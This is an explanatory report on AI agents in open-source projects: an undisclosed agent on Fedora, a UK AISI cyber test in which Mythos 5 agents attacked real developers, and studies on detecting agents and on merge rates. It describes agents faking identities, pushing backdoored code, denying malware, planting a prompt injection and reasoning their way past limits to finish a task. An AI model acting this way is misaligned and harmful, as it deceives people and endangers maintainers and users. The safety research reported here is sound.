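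The agent seems to have won this argument without relying on the old account's reputation. That account's ten years of history had given the agent power over bug reports, but it used a different name on GitHub, where Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team recalled that it "initially looked like a new eager contributor". Kolman said the team spent a lot of time on its pull requests. Its replies were a bit odd but always plausible, and it neither ignored questions nor picked fights.

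The Anaconda agent answered everything, which is a problem for reviewers who judge newcomers by how they respond to feedback. Reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey gave a professional response more weight than almost anything else about a newcomer. The agent's replies also contradict an LWN reader's 2025 claim that people could recognise AI-written reports because the senders never answered questions. An agent can produce another page of argument in seconds, while the maintainer has to read each one and work out whether it makes sense, and a tired reviewer may merge a change just to end the conversation.

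### Who was behind the Fedora account?

On 27 May, after another contributor pointed out suspicious changes in Bugzilla, Williamson wrote to the account's owner and copied two of Fedora's public mailing lists. He assumed that the owner was trying to help and asked them to make the agent "substantially less autonomous". The owner replied privately that someone had stolen their login details and that they had not been running the AI. A later public message under their name said that they had regained control of their accounts and named their real GitHub account.

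Williamson found that that GitHub account was an hour old. The messages also didn't read much like the owner's emails from earlier years, and he suspected that a language model had written them or helped to. He didn't know whether the owner was telling the truth, had run the agent all along, or had lost control of their email to an attacker who was now writing in their name. Another contributor, Kevin Fenzi, removed the owner's Fedora account from all its groups, so that it could no longer close or reassign reports. The motive was still unknown when Brockmeier wrote about the case two weeks later.

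By then, some of the agent's code had reached users. Anaconda's developers released version 45.5 on 26 May, the day before Williamson's message. They reverted the incorrect fix, but two related pull requests had already shipped in that version, according to the Linux news site It's FOSS. Version 45.6, released on 2 June, reversed the changes.

Kolman raised the possibility that this was preparation for an attack like the one on XZ Utils, which would have looked much the same at this stage. He added that he was "not saying this was it".

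His theory has some merit. An installer has complete control of the computer it is setting up, and the LXQt component decides which programs get extra privileges, so an attacker would want to change either. If the owner's login details were stolen, the thief probably wanted to do more than fix bugs.

But the agent's behaviour in Bugzilla was a bad way to prepare a secret attack. It took over dozens of reports in public, annoyed the people whose trust it would have needed, and gave itself away. Image viewers and audio tools are also poor targets. Williamson reviewed the account's Bugzilla activity for the year and the related pull requests, and found nothing that looked "outright malicious". A badly supervised agent like MJ Rathbun would have left much the same traces and is the likelier explanation, though it requires either that the owner's story was false or that someone stole an account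 for no good reason.

### The test at the UK AI Security Institute

In the third case, the operator is known to be the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government that tests how dangerous new AI models could be. One of its tests is a cyber range, a simulated company network that an agent tries to break into. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents went beyond the simulation's intended limits and acted against real people on the internet.

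AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two versions of the range. The institute found 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model sold for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which cites Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of 35. But The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against using these numbers to compare the models, because AISI has not established that it tested them under the same conditions. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent pursuing one plan.

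That agent worked for 34.5 hours. According to Gooding's post for Socket, *UK Cyber Test*, it searched the public internet for words connected with the fictional company and found two real developers whose projects matched by coincidence. It then wrongly convinced itself that a computer in the simulated network would automatically install the next version of their software, and that putting malicious code into a project would therefore let it into the network. Neither developer had any connection with the test.

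The agent chose myNetwork, a program that scans computer networks. It looked up the developers' email addresses and GitHub activity, created accounts under invented names, and opened a pull request containing a working bug fix and malicious code. If the maintainer had merged it, the malicious code could have run on the computers of anyone who worked on myNetwork and, after the next release, anyone who downloaded it.

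Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malicious code while trying to build a reputation of his own. More than 20 employers had turned him down for summer internships, he told Reuters, so he had gone to GitHub to find projects that he could help and that would improve his CV. The Reuters article appeared in the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026).

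Demir warned on the project's page that the request contained malware, which the agent denied. The agent then used a second account to pose as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork. As Brandt, it claimed to have reviewed the change and found nothing wrong, and said it hoped the maintainer would accept it. The agent also edited its earlier posts, replaced the malicious code more than once, and claimed that the original code was left over from private testing.

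Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He did not know he was arguing with an AI. He ran the code in a sealed-off environment, asked Anthropic's ordinary Claude chatbot for its opinion, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer agreed and refused the change "for security reasons".

The agent had also sent the developers five file transfers from invented senders, two of which carried malicious files. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them. The agent left a prompt injection for AI coding assistants in another project by the same developer.

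### What stopped the attack, and how much AISI's test contributed

In its summary, AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code. The Reuters account shows that Demir found it first, which makes the outcome look luckier. He had no role in the project and might easily have picked a different one that week. Without him, the maintainer might still have spotted the problem, but would have had to do so while an apparently satisfied user urged them to merge the code. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

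The institute was not watching the agents as they worked. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and reviewed the records.

AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, but some of the code did run. According to Gooding, the malicious code ran briefly in Demir's sealed-off environment but did not escape. In a different run, code from a Mythos 5 agent ran in at least 53 temporary environments that GitHub uses to check for software updates. AISI found no sign that it got further into GitHub's systems.

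The test conditions made all this easier. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks. It wanted to measure the most they could do, and says many testers work this way. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that a model with safety training would not need to be told.

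In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the instructions also mistakenly declared the intended way into the network off limits, so the agent could not complete the task within the rules. A person in that position could have reported that the task was impossible. AISI thinks very hard tasks push models towards breaking rules, but says this cannot be the whole explanation, since agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

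The institute urged caution in interpreting the case. It had seen a few events under unusual conditions, could not say how likely they were elsewhere, and knew of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The internet connection was already open, so no agent had tried to break out of its sandbox.

Agents have also released harmful code without going through a maintainer. Gooding describes a separate test by Anthropic in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI took it down. On 11 May, hundreds of malicious packages were uploaded to RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, attribute them to internal OpenAI agents, an inference based only on the public packages.

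### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

Seeing Kai Gritun's instructions would help a great deal. For its own agents, AISI had the instructions and a complete record of everything the agents did and wrote. These show that nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, but they don't establish what the model thought was real.

At one point the agent wrote that it seemed likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But it kept treating the developers as characters in the exercise. The attack was a misunderstanding if the agent had good grounds for doing so, and otherwise the agent was rationalizing.

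Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out for AISI by replaying the decision. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its working notes with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that it could not reach anyone. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

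After about four such additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it was working on the task, it still attacked in every sample the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it attacked in three of 25 attempts.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The maintainer's repository contained a file of instructions for Claude, and Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted for the exercise, though human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and so allowed the agent to carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was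 probably to finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect and relies heavily on what the models wrote about their own thinking.

The misunderstanding theory looks weak after this, because the model attacked even in situations where it would have said, if asked, that the victim was real. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did its own analysis and called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI has also given the records to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

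Other models did similar things, though mostly less often. The researchers tested eight of them on 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as an open-source maintainer.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
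| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |

The high figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have been less careful than it would be on the real internet. The low figures aren't entirely reassuring either. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, not the harm it might do. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they suspected far more often that someone was testing their behavior. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

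These were all security challenges that required breaking into systems, so the rates are weak evidence of how an agent asked to fix bugs would behave. Still, the AISI case undermines an assumption behind much of the argument about Kai Gritun, that an agent is only as dangerous as its operator intends. AISI wanted to measure a model's abilities and ended up responsible for an attack on a volunteer's project.

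### The closest case to what Socket feared

Socket feared that an agent could earn maintainers' trust with useful work and then use that trust to gain influence. hackerbot-claw did the most damage of the three agents, but it didn't need maintainers' trust to do it. Safer workflows would have protected a project from it even if the maintainers had believed everything it said.

The AISI agent had the most hostile plan, and the user it invented resembles the people who pressed for Jia Tan's patches at XZ Utils. But the agent did not try to earn trust first. Gooding warns that an agent could generate all the signals that maintainers rely on, including a contributor's history, but this agent's accounts were less than two days old and had no history to show. When Demir objected, the maintainer had no particular reason to believe those accounts over him. An account with real merges in well-known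 projects, like Kai Gritun's, might have been harder to dismiss.

The Fedora case comes closest. The Anaconda team mistook an undisclosed agent for a promising newcomer, spent a lot of time on it, and merged a change that one of them had objected to. Related changes from the same source went out in a release. Nobody has shown that anyone meant harm, but Socket had argued that malicious instructions were "almost beside the point" in Kai Gritun's case, and the same reasoning applies here. The patch was merely incorrect, but it got in because a maintainer ran out of patience, and a harmful one could get in the same way.

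## Can maintainers recognise an AI contributor, and should it matter if the code is good?

The Anaconda team at Fedora mistook an AI agent for an eager newcomer, and nobody in the ESLint Plugin Unicorn thread mentioned AI until four days after the merge. Researchers who try to count agents' contributions also struggle to recognise them, even with more data and time than a maintainer has. They have tried using account names, commit signatures and writing habits, but each method misses many contributions.

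### Names and signatures

Agents are easiest to spot when they use their own accounts. The coding agent Devin, for example, opens pull requests from an account in its name. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually commits under its user's account but adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author. Aider, an open-source tool, adds "(aider)" to the author's name. Other agents leave only a configuration file in the repository, which shows that somebody prepared the project for an agent but not which commits the agent wrote.

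In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for all four kinds of trace and checked samples of the matches by hand. Every sampled match by account was correct. Matches by signatures in commit messages were correct 75% of the time in data up to October 2025 and about 90% in data up to April 2026. Matches by tags in author names were slightly less accurate overall, partly because some people are named Claude.

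Their best-known figure is that looking up bot accounts finds only 3.3% of Claude Code's commits. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) repeats it and credits the earlier paper. That paper's October 2025 data included 28,154 commits whose author had Claude's email address at Anthropic. Adding the commits with a Claude signature in the message raised the total to 850,157, so the email address alone identified 3.3% of them. In the April 2026 data, the share was 4.0%.

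The figure therefore compares one method with two methods combined. Nobody knows how many commits Claude Code made, because neither number includes commits from which users removed the signature. The figure also applies only to Claude Code. Looking up accounts works much better for an agent like Devin, which has its own.

Which agents appear most active also depends on whether one counts commits or pull requests. AIDev, a separate dataset of agents' pull requests, contains 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus could attribute only 843 commits to it. Projects usually combine all the commits in a Codex pull request into one when they merge it, which erases the signature. Claude Code shows the opposite pattern, with only 5,137 pull requests in AIDev.

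All of these traces are voluntary. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, point out that Claude Code's users can replace its signature with any text, and that users of Cursor, another coding agent, can switch its signature off. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) adds that agents sometimes quote each other's text, so a signature can occasionally identify the wrong agent. Kai Gritun's account had a name that could belong to a person, so a search for known agent accounts would have missed it.

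### Can software recognise an agent's writing?

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) trained software to recognise agents after deleting their signatures, names and standard templates. It used 33,580 pull requests by five agents and 6,618 supposedly by people, all from the AIDev dataset. On a test with balanced numbers of each, the software scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.85 using only the title and description. The code itself contributed very little, so the software recognised agents mainly by how they described their changes. At least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human openly mentioned an agent.

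Balanced tests make a detector look better than it would be in practice, because most commits in real projects don't come from known agents. Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on 2.7 million commits, about 6% of which carried an agent's signature before the researchers removed it. The best detector found half of these, but only a third of the commits it flagged had carried a signature. At those rates, in a project with 1,000 commits, it would catch about 29 of the 59 signed by agents and flag another 59 counted as human. Some of those may also be agents' work, since the researchers had to count every unsigned commit as human.

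The detectors relied mostly on length. A typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's in the same repositories. When the researchers compared commits of similar size, the best detector could tell Claude Code's from a person's only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy fell to 52% if its training had not included Claude Code. An OpenClaw operator can choose the model and write the instructions, so an operator who wanted to avoid detection could start by asking for short messages.

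Maintainers have more information than these detectors, since they know the project and can ask questions, but it is hard to measure how accurately they recognise AI contributors. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* covers 1,786 pull requests that maintainers of popular projects had marked as slop by July 2026. Only 14% of the contributors had disclosed their use of AI at the start, and fewer than 2% more admitted it when asked. In 117 cases, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the request looked AI-generated. About 4% of the contributors objected, which could mean the maintainers were usually right or that most people didn't think it was worth arguing. The study could not include agents that maintainers failed to notice.

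Sometimes even a close look doesn't show whether AI wrote a contribution. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to a media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed his comment. The contributor said that AI had only autocompleted some of the code. None of the commits had a signature, and the researchers could not tell who was right.

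An account's behaviour may be a better clue than its prose. The slop study describes an automated check in one large project that flags new accounts and accounts that make unusually many forks within 24 hours. Kai Gritun's account was new and had forked dozens of repositories in eleven days, so the check would have flagged it at least for being new. But a patient operator could easily avoid both signs.

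### How often do projects merge agents' work?

The largest recent comparison concerns infrastructure code, the files that describe the servers, networks and permissions a system needs so that a program can set them up automatically. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) analysed 349,156 pull requests opened in 49,241 repositories between January 2025 and May 2026.

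The researchers called an agent disclosed if it had opened the pull request from its own account or if the request carried its signature. They checked every commit in the other requests for traces such as a co-author line or an agent's email address, and called the agent "silent" if they found one. They counted the remaining requests as automation if they came from accounts that GitHub lists as bots, which are mostly programs that update dependencies, and as human otherwise.

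| Source of the pull request | Number | Merged | Merge rate compared with people's in the same repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199,343 | 78.9% | |
| Silent agents | 27,842 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |
| Automation bots | 111,192 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |

The last column also adjusts for the size of the change, the tool and the month. This reverses the silent agents' lead because people tend to use those agents in projects that merge most pull requests anyway. In repositories with silent agents, maintainers merged 86% of people's own pull requests, compared with 76% elsewhere.

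The researchers checked whether the type of change explained the gaps by having a language model sort 231,151 of the requests and reviewing samples by hand. They also limited how many requests came from any one repository. Silent agents were then 2.1 points behind people and disclosed agents 8.4 points behind, and adjusting for the type of change made no difference. Silent agents did about as well as people on most types, including new infrastructure and, more tentatively, bug fixes. They did worse on version upgrades, documentation and tests, though the model often misclassified documentation and tests. Disclosed agents were 6 to 12 points behind on everything except tests, where the estimate was too uncertain to interpret.

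Barrak and colleagues also looked for choices that may waste computing resources, such as oversized servers or logs that nobody deletes. They compared 2,645 pairs of pull requests, one from an agent and one from a person in the same repository at about the same time. Agents introduced at least one such problem in 10.4% of their pull requests and people in 10.3%. Some of these choices may not be mistakes, since the code or repository gave a reason for a quarter of the problems the researchers confirmed. The comparison didn't cover ordinary bugs or security holes.

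A maintainer could have recognised the "silent" agents in this study by opening the commits and seeing the signature. An agent that removed every trace would have been counted as a person, and Kai Gritun probably would have been too. If the human group included many such agents, the real differences could be larger than the measured ones.

### Do maintainers penalise disclosure?

Maintainers may mark work down when it has an AI's name on it, but the figures could also reflect how much checking a person had done first. A disclosed agent often opened the pull request itself, while an undisclosed agent's work came through a developer who had presumably decided it was worth sending. Maintainers merged 87% of the pull requests containing work by GitHub's Copilot when a developer submitted them and 70% when Copilot did. For Claude, the two figures were almost equal, at 88% and 90%.

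Maintainers' stated reasons don't help much. Barrak and colleagues read 60 refused pull requests from agents, of the types that did worst. In four cases, maintainers explicitly objected to agent-generated work, and all four requests came from disclosed agents. For 27 of the others, the researchers could find no reason.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each engineer, the researchers randomly varied whether the commit message mentioned AI and whether the author was described as junior or senior. Mentioning AI made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, but calling the author junior lowered both ratings.

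In an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but almost all of the effect came from reviewers who had not adopted such tools themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to write code. Some may not have noticed the label, which described a person who had used AI, not an agent working alone. Butler and colleagues cite an older experiment in which engineers more often rejected patches they believed a machine had written by itself. A volunteer maintainer who learned that Kai Gritun was an agent might have reacted more like those engineers.

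The disclosure penalty probably exists in some communities and not in others, but contributors have an incentive to stay quiet about using AI wherever they believe the penalty exists. De Icaza says he offered a small, tested bug fix to Godot, a program for making games, and openly described how he had used AI. The project rejected the fix under its AI rules. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements in its own copy of Godot, and he says it now just keeps useful fixes there. Someone less scrupulous could have sent the same fix without the explanation.

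Not disclosing that it was an AI did not obviously help Kai Gritun much. When Socket made its early count, fewer than a quarter of the projects the account had submitted code to had merged any of it. Barrak and colleagues did not separate strangers from a project's regular developers, and being a stranger may have hurt the account's chances more than an AI label would have.

### Does the pattern hold for other code?

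Infrastructure files differ from a JavaScript library in what they do and how people test them, so the 6-to-12-point gap may not carry over. But other work also finds that agents do worse. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two earlier comparisons. In one, popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. In the other, maintainers merged requests made with Claude Code less often than requests the same people had written themselves for the same projects. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that, for people and agents alike, the submitter's characteristics are the factor most strongly linked to whether a project merges a request.

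A rejection doesn't always mean that the code was bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 36% of agents' rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. Some code is also merged without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that use agents, this was at first true of more than half of agents' pull requests. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the rate for people's pull requests.

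How well a person supervises an agent also depends on how well they know the project. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 pull requests that 1,701 developers had made with agents up to August 2025. It called the most active fifth of developers "core" and the rest "peripheral". Core developers mostly used agents to write documentation and tests, while peripheral developers also used them to fix bugs and add features. Peripheral developers were more likely to merge an agent's work without running any automated checks.

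Both groups accepted about 74% of the agents' pull requests without changing the code, but many of these developers were merging work they had requested themselves, and they could choose tasks that suited the agent. Cynthia and colleagues included only developers who had worked on GitHub before coding agents arrived, which excluded anyone like Kai Gritun.

### The case for judging only the code

The main argument for ignoring who wrote a change is that agents' fixes increasingly work. De Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library that lets programs display a text terminal, and estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests he receives. The early AI fixes he saw treated symptoms, showed no understanding of the system, and were not worth merging. Over the past year, he writes, they have got closer, "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". Many still need work, but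 he remembers when users only reported bugs and waited for him to find a free evening to fix them.

Khosravani and Mockus found that developers later undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of people's commits in the same projects. They undid commits by another agent, OpenHands, slightly more often than people's. A low reversal rate doesn't prove that code is good, since a poor change can go unnoticed for years. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, which found that merging was a poor guide to the quality of the code afterwards.

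There is also a practical argument for judging only the code. If the best detector wrongly flags two people for every agent it finds, a project that refuses code on suspicion will mostly turn away people, while one that relies on disclosure will mostly turn away honest contributors. Looking only at the code avoids both problems, and maintainers have to take responsibility for whatever goes into the project anyway.

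De Icaza accepts that responsibility, but he wants to judge more than the code. He asks for a person who understands the problem, has tested the fix and can discuss it. He complains about "Promptsplainers", people who paste a maintainer's objections into a chatbot and paste back the reply. He values pull requests largely because each one shows that a real user ran into a problem, which isn't true when an agent goes searching for easy bugs.

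### What a working fix leaves out

Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the data-processing software Apache DataFusion and two related projects, objects mainly to the burden of reviewing. Over the past year, the number and size of the pull requests have overwhelmed him. Some contributors sent more than ten in a day. Many pull requests included long descriptions of the code but little about the problem it was meant to solve. He now often takes weeks to reply to longtime contributors, and larger improvements to the software have slowed.

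Reviewers still have work to do when the code is correct, because somebody has to establish that it is correct and that the project wants it. The reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed did not reject code just because an AI wrote it, but they wanted a limited change, a reason that fitted the project, tests and someone who would look after the result. Without these, the reviewer has to do the missing work. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 12% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

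De Icaza responds by using AI for reviewing too, running patches through Claude and ChatGPT before he reads them line by line. They often find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. He is happy to pay for this himself. If a contributor disappears, he cleans up the code and merges it.

That saves time on each request but weakens the case for accepting it. If a maintainer's own AI can check and repair the fix, it could often have written it too. Lamb makes this point about contributors who pass his comments to a model and return its answer within minutes. He says he can do that himself and "I learn little from these exchanges". A stranger can still add knowledge of which problems matter in practice, which is why both men want to hear from people who use the software.

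A more basic objection is that nobody can hold an agent to account. If a fix causes trouble six months later, the maintainer may need the author to explain or repair it. An agent that starts each task afresh may remember nothing about the fix, and it has no reputation to lose. Its operator has one, but it is at risk only if people know who the operator is, and Kai Gritun's operator is still unknown.

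The usual reply is that human volunteers disappear too. Most newcomers in dparkmit's data never got a second change merged, so maintainers already expect to look after strangers' code themselves. A human contributor can also hide behind a false name, as "Jia Tan" did at XZ Utils. These points are fair for small fixes, but when code handles logins or installs other software, a reviewer may not be able to tell from the code alone whether it is safe. Judging whether the code is good then depends partly on trusting whoever wrote it, and maintainers have little basis for trusting an unknown operator, whether or not an AI wrote the code.

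Projects have also used review to train future maintainers. When an agent takes a task meant for a newcomer, as MJ Rathbun tried to do at Matplotlib, the project may get the fix but loses the chance to teach somebody. The agent's operator might learn from the reviewer's comments, but not if they leave the replies to the agent, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

Lamb no longer thinks open source is an especially good place to learn. An AI tool can explain a new programming language faster than an overworked maintainer. This weakens the training argument, but a project still needs people who know its history and will take over when the current maintainers leave. Besides users, Lamb now prioritises past contributors, changes that others have already approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable record elsewhere. He admits that this makes it harder for newcomers to build a record.

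An operator could get around his last two criteria by leaving an account alone for a year or by first collecting merges in less busy projects. His preference for old accounts therefore makes the kind of reputation Kai Gritun was building more valuable.

### Kai Gritun's merged fixes

Judged only as code, the narrow but correct change to ESLint Plugin Unicorn deserved to be merged. Lack of accountability is a weak objection to a change this small, because if it causes a problem, Sindre Sorhus can fix or remove a few lines in one rule without having to find the contributor. The same is probably true of the Clack fix, if the account wrote it.

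The objection about time is stronger, though mainly across all the projects together. Reviewing one small fix twice, as Sorhus did, takes little of one maintainer's time. But the account sent 103 requests, and if each took only ten minutes of someone's time, they would have taken about 17 hours in total, which no single maintainer could see.

The training was probably wasted too. Sorhus pointed to the project's shared list of types, which a newcomer would remember for the next contribution, but there is no sign that the account made another one there. Some of its fixes were also for bugs that suited a beginner, such as the Cloudflare one.

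Sorhus could judge the change well enough without knowing who had written it, so none of this means he should have refused the code. He apparently left it in place after a user told him the author was an AI. Knowing would have mattered more for how much time he spent explaining, and for what he did if the account came back and asked for a larger role. Kai Gritun could have told him in one sentence of the pull request, as it told Nolan Lawson at the start of its email.

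## What have GitHub and open-source projects changed, and would it have stopped Kai Gritun?

Until February 2026, GitHub assumed that a public repository should accept pull requests from anyone, and maintainers could restrict strangers only for a limited time. GitHub added two permanent settings on 13 February, the day after Kai Gritun's last known fork. According to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), maintainers can now turn pull requests off, which also hides existing ones, or accept them only from collaborators, who can change a project's code directly. In *New release*, GitHub conceded that some projects want to share their code without managing contributions.

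GitHub has since added more controls, mainly because of the number of pull requests. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests that began as an AI agent's draft rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. In April, GitHub began showing each contributor's role in a project's list of pull requests, so maintainers can see it before opening a request. In June, it let projects cap how many pull requests a stranger can have open at once. It also let them accept issues only from people with write access, as Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) describes.

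### Projects that refuse outside code

Either of the February settings would have kept Kai Gritun's code out of any project that turned it on. They came too late for ESLint Plugin Unicorn, where Sindre Sorhus had merged the account's change three days earlier.

Some projects now refuse all outside pull requests. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) names tldraw, which makes whiteboard software, and Flue, a framework for building AI agents. Both did so partly because most of the pull requests they received were AI-generated. Flue automatically closes each one, turning bug reports and proposed fixes into issues and feature requests into discussions. Flue's creator, Fred Schott, says there are "no hard feelings" and that his team then looks for the right way to bring people on. The maintainers prefer to have their own agents write the code.

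Flue's system would work well against reputation farming, because outsiders can't collect merges from a project that doesn't merge their code. If ESLint Plugin Unicorn had used it, Kai Gritun's fix would have become an issue about a problem someone had already reported.

A project's own agents can also leave less work for a stranger's agent. The AI SDK, a toolkit from the software company Vercel, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June. Vercel set up agents to do separate jobs, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and reviewing the fix. Four weeks later, the company said, these agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70% to 80% of issues. The Vercel engineer Lars Grammel told MacManus's readers in a video that a team can come to trust an agent whose instructions it wrote and whose record it knows. Nobody at the 95 repositories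 knew Kai Gritun's instructions. Vercel's agents would also probably have dealt first with the kind of easy bugs that Kai Gritun fixed.

But these are also the bugs that human newcomers start with. A project that takes no outside code would have turned away the programmer with the leap-day fix, and she would have had little chance to show that she could do more. She could still have reported the bug, unless the project had closed its issues to strangers too. Running a team of agents also costs money, which a company can find more easily than a volunteer can.

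None of GitHub's settings would have affected the email to Nolan Lawson. A project that shuts strangers out of its repository may get more emails like it, since strangers have few other ways to reach the maintainers.

### Limits on the number of requests

The cap is a milder measure. Someone without write access who reaches a project's limit must close a pull request, or have one merged, before opening another (GitHub, 2026). Drafts do not count towards the limit, and a project can exempt trusted people. Since August, an organisation has been able to set the limit for all its repositories in one place (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

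Caps on pull requests suit projects like Apache DataFusion, where Andrew Lamb saw some contributors send more than ten in a day. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, quotes two maintainers who like the caps. One of them, Nicholas Tindle of the AI project AutoGPT, told GitHub that knowing a contributor hasn't just opened five or ten bad requests "makes it much easier to want to look."

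The cap on open pull requests would have been almost useless against Kai Gritun. *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (Choinière, 2026), written by a maintainer of the mapping software GRASS, reports that a project can choose any limit from 1 to 1,000. Even if all 95 repositories had chosen 1, the account could still have opened one pull request in each, so the cap would have blocked at most eight of the 103. It would have blocked fewer if maintainers had merged or closed a first request before the second arrived.

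GitHub acknowledged this gap in its *Maintainer Month Update* in late May, writing that a cap for each repository "doesn't help when someone opens PRs across hundreds of repositories" and that it was exploring a limit for the whole site. On 18 June, *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026) still described controls across repositories as something GitHub was exploring, and there is no sign that it has introduced any.

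A project can look at a contributor's public activity elsewhere. Hugging Face Transformers, for example, automatically checks for new accounts and large numbers of forks. But only GitHub can stop an account from opening pull requests in other projects.

A commenter below GitHub's update asked for something simpler, a "High Activity" label beside the name of anyone who had opened more than about 30 pull requests or issues in the past week. The commenter said longtime members of their project were spending up to half an hour at a time explaining to bots why a report or request was wrong. The commenter thought the bots were deliberately spreading their activity across the site, and described accounts that file 45 issues in 43 projects in a day.

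Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in at most 13 days, or about 55 a week. At a steady pace, it would have received the label on its fourth day. Sorhus would then probably have seen the label while reviewing the change to ESLint Plugin Unicorn. He might have merged the code anyway, but he would have had a reason to ask who had sent it.

Under a hard limit of 30 requests a week, the account could still have sent all 103 in about three and a half weeks, and the slower pace would have made it less likely to attract Socket's attention. An operator could also divide the work among several accounts. GitHub's terms allow each person only one free machine account, but to enforce this, GitHub would have to discover that the accounts belonged to the same person.

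A limit across projects would also catch some people who do a lot of useful work. The maintainer who sent 575 pull requests to Perl modules in three weeks would have exceeded it several times, and so might a security researcher who finds the same flaw in a hundred projects and offers each a fix. The label is less harmful because it doesn't block anyone, although tired maintainers might start closing labeled requests unread.

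### Exemptions for older accounts

On 28 October, according to Pipeline Mag, GitHub began letting projects automatically exempt some contributors from the cap. A project can exempt accounts above a certain age, people with a certain number of merged pull requests in that repository, or both. GitHub did not suggest a particular age or number.

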